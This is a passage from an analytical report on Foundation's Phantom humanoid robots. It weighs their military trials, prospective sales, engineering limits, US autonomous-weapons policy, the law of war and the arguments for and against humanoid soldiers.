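Pathak told CNBC that the tests had proved the robots could do supply pickups that now put soldiers in danger, The Next Web reported. In a typical pickup, a drone or vehicle leaves a bundle of food, batteries or ammunition in the open, and a soldier has to leave the shelter to fetch it, possibly in view of an enemy drone. A robot that could fetch the bundle and carry it back down the steps into the shelter would spare a soldier that risk.

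This is one of the better arguments for a robot with legs and hands. LeBlanc made a similar point to TIME, saying that bunkers are hard for drones to get into. But "proved" is a strong word for a trial with two robots and no published results. To judge the trial, an army would want to know how many pickups the robots attempted, how many they completed without help, and whether they did so in mud, at night or with the radio jammed.

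Foundation expected its trials in Ukraine to help it win more work from the US military, according to Militarnyi. Pathak said his talks with government officials had moved on from research to using robots on a larger scale. He told Semafor, "We want to be able to validate this year and scale next year." But after the MK1's performance in Ukraine, the company had a lot to fix before it could scale up.

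### Faults in the field

Militarnyi reports that the MK1 could carry only about 20 kg, was not waterproof and had too little battery life for wider use. InternetUA adds that the trials showed that the robot needed stronger joints and the ability to get up after a fall.

The MK1 could carry 20 litres of water, which weighs 20 kg and is enough for five or six soldiers to drink for a day. It couldn't carry a standard 155 mm artillery shell, which weighs more than twice as much. It couldn't carry a wounded soldier either, so it would be no use for evacuation, one of the main jobs of Ukraine's ground robots.

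The battery complaint is slightly puzzling because the BBC reported in June that the MK1 it saw had no battery. Foundation probably fitted batteries to the robots it sent to Ukraine and ran the one in San Francisco on mains power. Either way, the robot was far from able to spend a day outdoors on its own.

Falls are especially serious near the front. If the robot falls in open ground under enemy drones, its owners have to abandon it or risk the soldiers it was meant to protect to retrieve it. Militarnyi also warns that a captured robot could reveal sensitive data. That risk would be greater if the robot had been mapping the insides of Ukrainian positions.

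Pathak told Euronews that the first model could withstand falls of 12 to 15 G and that its successor could withstand nearly 100 G. A rough calculation shows why the first figure was too low. If a rigid pole as tall as the MK1 tips over, its top hits the ground at about 7 metres a second. The distance it needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 15 G, the top of the pole needs about 17 cm to stop, which would take something like a thick mattress. At 100 G it needs less than 3 cm, which a padded shell or soft soil might provide. A robot can reduce the impact by bending its knees or putting out its arms, but the MK1 clearly had little margin for a fall on frozen ground or concrete.

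Militarnyi reports that Foundation planned to send the improved model to Ukraine in 2026. Any robots it sent that year would have been prototypes, since production was not due to start until 2027.

### Ukraine's wheeled and tracked robots

Ukraine already uses robots for the jobs Foundation tested its humanoids for there. According to 404 Media, flying drones have created wide no-man's-lands between Russian and Ukrainian positions, and anyone carrying supplies across them is an easy target. Ukrainian units therefore send uncrewed ground vehicles instead.

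RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026) gives a figure far beyond anything in the humanoid industry outside China. Twenty-five thousand is half the number of robots Foundation plans to build and at least 125 times the number it built in 2026. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, a British defence think tank, says it is "a matter of time" before robots from the two sides start fighting each other.

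Ukraine's ground robots reportedly carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026. Foundation delivered its two Phantoms the following month. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026) reports that one purpose of sending them was to help engineers see how the technology performs in combat. Makers of wheeled and tracked robots learn this every day from thousands of missions.

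Ukrainian ground vehicles are also cheap. A startup could build one called the Odyssey in a shed in four days, according to an Associated Press report carried by MPR News (2024). It cost $35,000, about a tenth of the price of an imported model. Prices may well have changed since then, but a defence Phantom at $300,000 costs more than eight times as much.

The difference is even larger per kilogram carried. The table's 100 kg load for a tracked vehicle at the Odyssey's price is an assumption, and it is modest for a supply vehicle.

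| | Price | Load | Price per kilogram of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom MK1, at its approximate cost | $150,000 | 20 kg | $7,500 |
| Phantom MKII, if it sells at the defence price | $300,000 | 90 kg, held close to the body | About $3,300 |
| Tracked vehicle, at the Odyssey's 2024 price | $35,000 | 100 kg (assumed) | $350 |

Armies lose many ground robots to drones, mines and artillery, so the price of each robot matters. If the enemy destroys one robot in every 20 missions, each mission costs an average of $1,750 in lost tracked vehicles or $15,000 in lost Phantoms. Phantom would have to survive more than eight times as many missions to match the tracked vehicle's cost per mission. It might be harder to spot in a ruined building, but it would be at a disadvantage in an open field because it is taller than a tracked vehicle and probably slower with a load.

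The MK1 is also more complicated than a tracked vehicle. Militarnyi notes that it has about 20 motors, each of which has to work reliably. A simple tracked vehicle can drive and steer with two, and if one fails, the vehicle stops without falling over.

A tracked vehicle can't climb a ladder, open most doors or lift a box onto a shelf. A vehicle could carry 100 kg across the open ground, and a humanoid could unload it at the bunker. This would suit Phantom better than walking the whole way. But the soldiers in the bunker could unload the vehicle themselves once it was under cover, in which case the humanoid would reduce the risk very little for its price.

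In July 2026 Ukraine was planning a grant competition for humanoid robots, while its army kept buying simpler machines. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, argues that cost and the limits of the technology still favour wheels. A government can reasonably fund humanoids while buying simpler machines, because a grant for a few prototypes costs little and would show whether legs are worth paying for. The competition is a sign of official interest in humanoids in general, but it doesn't show how Ukrainian officials rated Phantom, and the winners could become Phantom's competitors.

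404 Media doubts that even the existing ground vehicles can replace infantry, although President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has praised them. The US Army, the customer Foundation most wants, is also trying out ground vehicles, which are cheaper than humanoids. 404 Media reports that the Army has been testing one called ULTRA in the country of Georgia.

### Talks with the Israeli military

In November 2026 LeBlanc told the Financial Times that Foundation was discussing supplying up to 1,000 robots to the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels* (Even Chen, 2026) summarizes the interview. LeBlanc said he had met senior IDF officers in September for preliminary talks and had toured tunnels in the Gaza Strip with a Phantom MK1. The robots would scan tunnels dug by Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, find tripwires and disarm booby traps before soldiers went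 in.

Israel has not confirmed any of this. The IDF passed the newspaper's questions to the Defence Ministry, which declined to comment. By 12 November nobody had published a contract, order, price or delivery date, according to Even Chen.

LeBlanc described the talks as preliminary but also said the company was dealing directly with the IDF's chief of staff. Both could be true if a senior officer showed early interest. The Telegraph went further, reporting that Israel was expected to buy up to 1,000 robots. Later, *Eric Trump’s Company Moves to Send 1,000 Humanoid Combat Robots to Gaza* (Wilkins, 2026) also made the deal sound closer than it was by referring to a "decision" to send the robots. Its source, a WIRED report, describes only talks about a sale. Wilkins also identifies the robot as the MKII, a more plausible choice than the MK1 for damp, dusty tunnels.

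The tour is weak evidence that Phantom can work underground. Even Chen's summary, in which LeBlanc goes through the tunnels with a robot, doesn't include how far the robot walked or whether it found anything. The IDF would presumably have taken a visitor only into tunnels its soldiers had already cleared.

LeBlanc also had good reason to promote a large sale. Foundation had failed to pay its staff on time about two weeks before the interview appeared, and an order for 1,000 robots would have been worth far more than all its known military contracts. In the same interview, he said that Foundation and a company it had bought had received more than $70 million in contracts and funding from the US military, nearly three times the usual figure of $24 million. He may have included Boardwalk's earlier work, but Even Chen points out that LeBlanc is the only source for the number. Pathak dismissed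 LeBlanc, the only person who had described the talks in detail, on 25 November.

The value of such a deal is unclear because reports disagree about the price. Politis writes that military customers buy each robot for about the price of a one-year factory lease, which would put 1,000 robots at $100 million. The Telegraph's figure of $150,000 each gives $150 million, and the US military's reported price gives $300 million. At the two lower prices, Foundation would make no profit unless the MKII turned out much cheaper to build than the MK1.

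Even if Israel had signed an order for 1,000 robots, at Foundation's 2026 rate of production most of them would have arrived late in 2027 or afterwards, and the order would have taken a large share of the year's output. Armies normally buy a few machines to test before they order hundreds, so an Israeli contract for ten robots would be a more convincing sign of a future sale than talks about 1,000.

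### Walking through a tunnel

Tunnels are one of the few places where a human shape could give a robot an advantage. Hamas built its tunnels for people, with ladders, steps and doors that stop most wheeled and tracked robots. Flying drones can enter, but their batteries run out quickly and they can't lift a hatch or move a crate.

Many of the tunnels are about a metre wide and two metres high. The MKII, at 183 cm, would have about 17 cm of headroom standing straight. Where the roof is lower or has partly collapsed, it would have to crouch, which would strain its knee joints.

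If a robot's thigh and shin are each 45 cm long, lowering its hips by 9 cm moves its knee about 20 cm forward. Whenever the 80 kg MK1 stood on one leg in that position, its knee would have to hold roughly 150 newton-metres, close to the legs' peak of about 160. The robot could take a few crouched steps under a beam, but its knees would probably overheat if it walked like that for 100 metres. It could bend at the waist instead, but its head cameras would then point at the floor unless it could tilt them up.

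A fall would also cause more trouble underground than outdoors. An 80 or 90 kg robot lying across a metre-wide passage would block it, and soldiers would have to climb over the robot or drag it out, perhaps with an unexploded booby trap just beyond it. Four-legged robots are lower and steadier, though they would have more trouble with ladders than humanoids would. The team that won the 2021 final of the Subterranean Challenge, a US government contest for underground robots, relied mainly on four-legged robots.

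Phantom relies on cameras, so it would also have to carry its own light, and it could have trouble seeing tripwires because they are so thin. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a wire half a millimetre thick covers a quarter of a pixel from 2 metres away. The wire fills a whole pixel only at 50 cm, a distance the MK1 would cover in 0.3 seconds at top speed. Sharper cameras, a lamp held at an angle and walking very slowly would all help.

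Disarming a trap is harder still. Some tripwires set off the charge when cut, because the wire goes slack, so a person clearing traps has to identify the type of tripwire and then handle small parts gently. The Phantom MK1's simple hands are poorly suited to this. The robot could more easily carry a small explosive charge to the trap and retreat, or set the trap off by walking into it.

Using robots to set off traps would save soldiers' lives, but it would also destroy the robots. An army would want the cheapest machine that can reach the traps. If each trap destroyed a $300,000 humanoid, the army would soon look for something simpler, such as a small tracked robot that soldiers lower down the shaft on a rope.

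### Radio underground

A radio signal from the surface can't pass through deep rock and soil, so it has to travel along the tunnel. This can work quite well in a straight stretch, because waves much shorter than the tunnel's width bounce along between its walls.

The walls still absorb part of the signal at every bounce. Measured in decibels, the loss per metre follows an approximate rule:

loss per metre ∝ wavelength² ÷ width³

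A radio signal loses about 64 times as many decibels per metre in a tunnel one metre wide as in a road tunnel four metres wide. Shorter waves lose less, so a signal at 2.4 gigahertz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, loses about a seventh as many decibels per metre as one at 900 megahertz.

Short waves don't bend well around corners. Suppose 1 percent of the signal gets past each sharp bend. The operator would then receive a ten-thousandth of it after two bends and a millionth after three. Blast doors and rubble weaken the signal further, so the operator could lose contact just as the robot finds something.

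Robots in the Subterranean Challenge dealt with this by dropping small radio relays behind them, each within range of the last. Phantom could carry a bag of relays and place one by hand at every corner. But each relay adds a little delay, and if somebody removes one, the robot loses contact with everything behind that point. A fibre-optic cable would work around corners, but it could snag on a tripwire the robot had just stepped over.

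The robot could instead explore alone and come back with a map. Satellite navigation wouldn't work underground, so it would have to track its position by matching each camera picture with the next, and small errors would add up. If it misjudged distance by 1 percent, it would be 5 metres out after 500 metres, enough for the map to show a side passage under the wrong house. Bare concrete walls make the errors worse because one stretch looks much like another.

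Foundation says the robots in Ukraine mapped the insides of buildings, which is useful practice for tunnel work in Gaza. But buildings have windows, furniture and rooms of different shapes, and the radio link is usually better than in a tunnel. Israel would have to send a Phantom down an unlit tunnel with several bends, and nobody walking beside it, to find out whether it can do the job in Gaza.

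### The US–Mexico border

In August 2026 Pathak said Foundation had shown Phantom to Department of Homeland Security officials as a robot that might help patrol the border with Mexico. The department said it had no agreement, pilot or contract with Foundation.

These statements are compatible, since officials can watch a demonstration without agreeing to anything. They also fit *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026), which reported that the government was meeting humanoid companies but that any contracts were still some way off. The word "seeking" in the title is therefore rather strong. Still, the department's answer makes this the clearest of the three cases, because neither Ukraine's government nor Israel's is known to have made a similar statement about its dealings with Foundation.

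Phantom seems poorly suited to patrolling the whole border, which is about 3,145 km long, much of it hot, open country. If each robot walked back and forth along 5 km at the MK1's top speed, the border would need about 630 robots on duty at once. If they spent as long charging as walking, it would need about 1,260, at a cost of $378 million. Even then, up to an hour and a half could pass between visits to the same spot, and most adults could outrun the robot. A camera on a tower can watch several kilometres continuously, and a drone can follow someone much faster than Phantom can.

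A humanoid might be more useful in small spaces built for people, such as the inside of a lorry, a warehouse at a border crossing or a smuggling tunnel. In 2022 the department's research arm announced that it was testing four-legged robots from Ghost Robotics for border patrols. These would be an obvious alternative to Phantom on rough ground.

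## Arming the robot: tests so far and the rules that apply

Foundation has talked about arming Phantom since 2025, but the closest it has come in public is a video of the robot loading a mortar. Pentagon policy would allow even a robot that chooses its own human targets, if senior officials approve it first.

### Foundation's statements on weapons

In November 2025, the company said that the robots would not be autonomous and that people would operate them and decide whether to fire, Electronics360 reported. As of December, Phantom could carry 44 pounds, including weapons.

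By February 2026, Foundation had told NBC Bay Area that it was in talks with Trump administration officials about arming the robots. According to Abdullahi, LeBlanc called the robots "great weapons" and compared them to a shotgun, which he said is terrifying in a criminal's hands but a godsend in a sheriff's. Only the company has described these talks. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *San Francisco Startup Pitches Trump Admin on Arming Robots for U.S. Military* also cites Foundation as the source for the administration's interest.

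Pathak hinted at something more definite in an interview that WIRED published after Eric Trump's television appearance on 23 April. "We have some kinetic things we're exploring," he said, using a military term for weapons that act by physical force. He expected to unveil something within a couple of months. The mortar video came out in May, so it may be what he meant.

In June Pathak told the BBC about "frontline weaponisation", meaning robots that engage and neutralise threats. According to the BBC article, which Hiru News republished, this is well in the future. The MK1 had no proper wrists, and Pathak said the next hands would have wrists that help the robot fire weapons. It isn't certain that Foundation can build hands able to work a weapon designed for a person. In September Tangermann (2026) wrote in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* that the MK1 still did not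 appear ready to hold a gun.

By late November the firm sounded more cautious. InternetUA reported that the company's defence work centred on logistics, and that it did not rule out armed versions if the US military asked for them. This condition is a weak restriction, because hardly anyone except an army would order an armed humanoid.

There is little sign that the US military has asked for an armed humanoid robot. Foundation's US pilot covers handling weapons but not firing them. When WIRED asked about the company's government contracts, Foundation gave details of two inherited from Boardwalk and three that came through IHMC, the Florida research institute. IHMC's military humanoid projects focus on non-combat uses, according to the BBC. The contracts that came through IHMC make it more likely that Foundation's $24 million overlaps with the institute's own $24.8 million Navy contract.

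### The mortar video and the tests in Ukraine

Footage that Foundation released in May 2026 shows Phantom loading a mortar, a short tube that fires shells in a high arc. A small crew normally operates a mortar, dividing up the work of choosing the target, aiming and loading. *Killer robots are on the horizon*, a Washington Post article (Duncan, 2026), describes the robot as moving "gingerly".

Loading takes strength and steady hands but no judgement about targets. With many mortars, however, loading the shell also fires it. A robot could therefore fire a mortar while doing what a company might reasonably call "handling".

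Duncan does not report whether the shell was live or whether a person was steering the robot. If an operator moved the arms, the video is evidence that Phantom's hands can hold and place a shell, but not that its software could do the job alone. An army would also want to know how often the robot fails. A robot that loaded 99 percent of shells correctly would still make at least one mistake in about 40 percent of 50-shell missions, and a dropped live shell could kill people nearby.

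Enemy artillery often fires back at mortar positions, so a robot loader could spare a soldier that danger. But the loader doesn't need a human shape. The Next Web reported that Russia is deploying a system called Kurier that loads and fires a mortar without human input.

Accounts differ on what Foundation did with weapons in Ukraine. Before the two robots arrived, Abdullahi reported that they would be unarmed. In June Pathak told the BBC that the testing there included weaponisation. In November InternetUA described the same trials as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. The Next Web wrote that no humanoid had ever fired a weapon in a conflict.

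These accounts are compatible if "weaponisation" meant carrying or gripping weapons, or trying them out away from the front. Pathak told Euronews that weapon tests would start the following year at the earliest, which also suggests that Foundation had done little shooting. Without a description of any weapon test in Ukraine, the BBC's statement is weak evidence that an armed Phantom exists.

### Foundation's promise of human approval

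Foundation supports military use of its robots as long as a person makes the final decision on force. Pathak told the BBC that a person should approve lethal force before the robot uses it. But he said the robot might have to fire by itself to avoid a catastrophic outcome, and that approval is less critical in some other situations.

According to Duncan, Pathak went further in August and wanted to gradually reduce human involvement where speed matters, such as when a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives.

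A minute is plenty for an operator who is already watching the robot's video. Looking at a target and pressing a button takes a few seconds, and a good link adds a fraction of a second. A minute is too short only if the link is down or the operator is busy, so the need for this exception depends largely on how many robots each person supervises.

Pathak imagines a ground force of hundreds of thousands of humanoids, and an army would want each operator to supervise several of them. But if one operator supervises ten robots in the same fight, and each flags a target every 30 seconds, the operator has three seconds for each decision. At that pace approval becomes a formality, and commanders would be tempted to stop requiring it.

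The promise is also voluntary, and a military customer might not accept it. The Pentagon moved to require AI vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Foundation has never set such a firm limit, and a startup that needs military money would find it hard to keep one. How much control a person has over an armed Phantom will therefore depend mainly on the Pentagon's rules.

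### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out US policy. It does not require a human in the loop, although The Next Web wrote that it does. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, made the same mistake about the directive's first version, from 2012, when he said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorize an attack. He was "simply wrong," according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

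The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define "appropriate", and the right level can vary with the weapon. The Navy's Close-In Weapon System, for example, is a highly automated gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and its crew could not consider each shot separately in the few seconds available.

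Michael Horowitz, a defence official under President Biden, told Duncan that with more autonomous weapons "the last point of human responsibility changes" but humans remain responsible. A commander might exercise enough judgement by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what targets, without seeing the person it attacks.

The directive's two main categories are autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon that can choose its own targets is autonomous, even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may still find and track possible targets, rank them and decide when to fire. People routinely confuse these terms, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

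Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

At the first review, the officials check whether the design:

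- leaves room for appropriate human judgement;
- keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended;
- accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets.

The second review requires evidence from tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy attempts to defeat the weapon. The military must also be able to reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unexpected ways. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

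Realistic tests would be hard for Phantom to pass. Robert Griffin, who studies humanoid robots at IHMC, told the BBC that soldiers have fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer at MIT, told WIRED that he expects humanoids to need more than a decade to work reliably in complex, unfamiliar places. An anonymous roboticist who knows Foundation was far more optimistic and surprised that armies weren't already sending humanoids through doors first.

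A few autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. Most of these are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles, and they may target only equipment, not people. None of the exemptions would cover a robot that enters a building to shoot at enemy fighters. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive also leaves out much of what Foundation does. It exempts unarmed robots, including a Phantom that only fetches supplies. Early research comes before formal development, and tests and experiments don't count as fielding. The Army could therefore probably let a Phantom choose its own targets in a firing-range test before any senior review.

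The directive also does not apply outside the Department of Defense. If Homeland Security armed a Phantom for border patrol, or if Ukraine or Israel bought one and used it in combat, they would not need the three officials' approval. A foreign sale would have to pass the usual US checks on transfers of military technology.

Outsiders might never learn whether the Pentagon had reviewed Phantom. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

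### Three ways to control an armed Phantom

Suppose the Army bought three Phantoms with identical bodies and rifles but different controls.

| | Operator fires remotely | Robot fires after approval | Robot chooses targets if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the target? | Operator | Usually software | Software, once the link is down |
| Who selects it for attack? | Operator | Operator | Software, once the link is down |
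| Category | At most semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Senior review? | No | No | Yes, before formal development and before fielding |

All three would need a legal review, realistic testing and trained operators.

The remotely fired Phantom is the simplest case. The operator looks through the robot's cameras, aims and shoots, much as the crew of a remotely piloted drone does. Software may keep the robot on its feet, but the operator decides when to use force. If the radio link fails, the robot can't fire.

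A Phantom that needs approval to fire might spot a man with a rifle in a doorway, mark him on the operator's screen and wait. The operator may approve one person or a specific group. "The four men on that roof" would probably count as a specific group, but "anyone in the building with a gun" is a general class of targets, so a robot acting on that order would be autonomous.

If the link fails after the operator approves a target but before the robot fires, the robot could still shoot and count as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. But ten seconds after the approval, the target may have surrendered. Under the directive, a weapon that can't finish an attack within the time its operator intended must stop or ask for new instructions. Without a link, Phantom can't ask, so it would have to stop. Foundation could build this in by making each approval expire after a couple of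 seconds.

A Phantom that chooses targets whenever it loses its link to its operator is an autonomous weapon, even if it asks permission for every shot while the link works. The Department of Defense's old policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a rule for this situation. If communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle was not allowed to select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen.

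The 2023 version doesn't include that sentence. The Army would still need senior review to add such a mode to Phantom, because the mode would make the robot autonomous. But if the three officials approved it, the robot could legally go into service under US policy. Pathak's exceptions for catastrophes and urgent situations would put Phantom in this category too.

### The 2026 rewrite

These answers may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was therefore 3 September. The Pentagon was still working on the update when Duncan reported on it on 21 August, and it's unclear whether the new version has since come out.

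A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns that a rapid rewrite of the autonomous weapons policy could speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He also asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). For Phantom, shorter testing could matter more than any new definition, because the robot has so far done little outside controlled surroundings.

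Congress was working on its own rules. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force. The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected stricter limits from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. As of August, the bill directed the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while keeping human commanders responsible for the use of force.

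Responsibility is a looser standard than approval. A commander can be responsible for everything a robot does during an hour in a building without approving any of its shots. Depending on its final wording, the bill might therefore permit all three Phantoms.

### Distinction and proportionality

Whatever the Pentagon decides, anyone who uses an armed Phantom in a war must follow the law of war. Two of its main rules are distinction and proportionality.

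Distinction means that attackers may target only fighters and military objects, not civilians. They also may not attack people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. These rules can be very difficult to follow when soldiers search a building, because fighters may not be wearing uniforms and a frightened resident may be holding a phone or a power drill.

Even fairly accurate software can make many mistakes if most people in the building are civilians. Suppose there are 2 fighters and 18 civilians, and the software classifies each person correctly 95 percent of the time. On average, it flags 1.9 fighters and 0.9 civilians as fighters, so about a third of the people it flags are civilians. An operator could catch many of these errors with time to look, but probably not in three seconds.

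Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Commanders have no formula for this comparison. If a sniper is firing from a flat next door to a family, the commander has to weigh the danger to the family against the importance of stopping the sniper, who may be shooting at an evacuation convoy two streets away. A Phantom in the stairwell would have no information about the convoy unless someone sent it by radio.

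The choice of weapon also matters. A single rifle shot inside the flat might endanger nobody else, but a mortar shell through the roof could kill the family. If Phantom had only loaded the mortar, the legal duty would fall on the people who chose the target and ordered the attack.

Using a robot could make it easier to obey these rules. A soldier who meets someone in a dark room may shoot at once to stay alive, whereas Phantom could wait another second to see what the person is holding. At worst the army would lose a machine, and protecting a machine justifies much less harm to civilians than protecting a soldier does. But this only helps if the army is willing to lose robots. If it programs them to shoot first because they are expensive, civilians could be in more danger than they would be with human soldiers.

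People have to make most of these judgements in advance for a Phantom that chooses its own targets. A commander could more easily justify sending it into a trench that holds only enemy soldiers than into an inhabited block of flats. Using the robot could be lawful in one place but not the other, so a legal review of its design can't settle every case.

### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although governments have discussed one at the UN for more than a decade. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 156 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations, The Next Web reported. The other 32 of the UN's 193 members abstained or did not vote.

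The vote was lopsided but not binding, since General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations. A group of government experts holds the detailed talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can stop an agreement. About 90 states have called for a new treaty, but a minority that includes the United States and Russia has blocked it.

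At the 2026 talks, US officials warned against global standards that might hamper innovation. One argued that human judgement and control in war "are often flawed, even when legally compliant", Duncan reported. But in August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban under international law.

The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, and they were due to submit a final report to the convention's members that November. It's unclear whether the members then agreed to negotiate a treaty, extended the talks or let them lapse.

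A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the United States could stay out. It could still affect Foundation's sales abroad if potential customers joined. Most proposals cover weapons that operate without meaningful human control, so they would be most likely to restrict a Phantom that chooses its own targets. A Phantom that needs an operator's approval for every shot would probably remain legal, although governments would have to agree on how much time and information the operator needs for that approval to count.

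## The arguments for and against humanoid soldiers

Armed humanoids could be legal and still be a bad idea. LeBlanc and Pathak think they are a good idea because they would spare soldiers and civilians, use equipment that armies already own, discourage wars and keep the United States level with China. A trial could check many of these claims, but it could not settle the ones about what a commander owes to soldiers and to the people they fight.

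### Sending a robot in before a soldier

LeBlanc calls it a moral imperative to send robots to war instead of soldiers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers die doing jobs such as entering a defended building.
2. A humanoid could do some of these jobs well enough.
3. A commander shouldn't ask a person to risk death for a job that a machine could do.
4. Armies should therefore send humanoids to do these jobs.

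The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended something close to the third premise in 2010. He argued that armies have a duty to use drones if the mission is justified and the drone can do the job about as well as a person would, and few people would disagree with a duty limited in this way.

But this reasoning supports any machine that can do the job, whatever its shape. Scott Patterson, who spent 11 years in the Marines and now runs a laundry robotics company, watched Foundation's mortar video and told Focal News, "You don't need a humanoid robot for that." He suggested an automatic turret instead. Small Wars Journal reports that in Ukraine, a ground vehicle costing $10,000 to $30,000 held a position that would otherwise have needed infantry. One defence Phantom costs as much as 10 to 30 of those vehicles, so an army with a fixed budget might spare more soldiers by buying the vehicles.

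LeBlanc's best reply is that cheaper machines can't reach some places, such as a low bunker at the bottom of a ladder. An army could check how common such places are by reviewing the buildings and bunkers its soldiers entered in the past year and counting those that a tracked robot or a small drone could not have entered. It could then send a Phantom through replicas of them.

Foundation's main evidence that a humanoid can do a soldier's job was its trial in Ukraine, which is now in serious doubt. In November 2026, Focal News reported that Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the company's team, said the robots never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organization, confirmed that no demonstrations had taken place. LeBlanc has since said by email that he never intended to imply that Foundation had given a demonstration. These statements contradict earlier accounts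 of Phantoms moving supplies and mapping buildings in Ukraine, nearly all of which came from Foundation. The trial shouldn't count as evidence for the second premise unless the company publishes records of it.

### A robot shaped like a soldier

Pathak and LeBlanc also have a practical argument for the human shape:

1. Doors, stairs, vehicles and weapons fit the human body.
2. A robot with the same shape could use all of them as they are.
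3. Buying such robots would be easier than changing or replacing the equipment.
4. A robot soldier should therefore be a humanoid.

In the TIME feature reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), LeBlanc gave heavy machine guns, grenade launchers and humvees as examples, and said that a humanoid "really unlocks the entire U.S. military".

The third premise is doubtful for all of his examples. The US Army already has thousands of remote weapon stations, motorized mounts with cameras that let a soldier aim and fire a heavy machine gun or a grenade launcher from inside a vehicle. The standard .50-calibre gun weighs about 38 kg without its tripod, nearly twice the MK1's safe payload, and soldiers normally fire it from a mount because of the recoil. Scout AI, another startup, is putting its software into existing vehicles and drones, so no robot has to sit at the wheel. In a test in February 2026,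 seven of its AI agents found and attacked a target vehicle without further human help.

A humanoid's main advantage would be that it could do many different jobs. An army could modify a truck to drive itself and build a separate machine to load mortars, but one humanoid might do both. This would be most useful for jobs that come up too rarely to justify a special machine.

Phantom isn't close to doing a soldier's job yet. During a visit in July, an MK1 failed to load mortar shells within 15 minutes, Focal News reported, while a trained crew can fire a dozen or more shells in one minute. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, told the site that the technology was "a decade or even more" behind what the market expects. Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, told TIME that humanoids were probably a couple of years from combat. Adcock,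 who sells military AI and sits on the board of the humanoid maker Figure, has a commercial interest in a short timetable.

The human shape can also make a robot look more capable than it is. Robert Griffin of IHMC told the BBC, in a report republished by Hiru News, that because a person could jump through a window of unknown height, land on uneven ground and find the way through an unfamiliar room, people assume a humanoid could too. Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps added that four-legged robots cross rough ground faster and more efficiently than humanoids.

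LeBlanc suggests that Phantom could confuse enemy surveillance because it gives off heat like a person. This is plausible, since the MKII's 500 to 750 watts is not far above the heat a soldier gives off when marching with a heavy pack. But an army that only wants a decoy could heat a mannequin for a few hundred dollars.

Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, finds the human shape "extra worrying" because people who get used to friendly humanoids in shops and homes may fail to recognize that an armed one is dangerous. Psychologists could test this by measuring how close people are willing to go to an unarmed humanoid and to an unarmed tracked robot.

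### Civilians inside the building

Pathak argued to Koetsier that humanoids would also save civilians:

1. If an army won't risk its soldiers in a building, it has to destroy the whole building to kill the fighters inside.
2. A robot could go in and attack only the fighters.
3. Sending the robot would therefore kill fewer civilians.

Pathak similarly argues in Politis that humanoids make sense as weapons only for missions that need precision, and that they would fill a gap left by drones.

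The first premise is too strong. According to The Independent (Uganda), Ukrainian drones can already fly through windows to kill particular people. An army can also surround a building and wait. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers came out of a building in Ukraine and surrendered to an armed ground robot, a kind of small tank.

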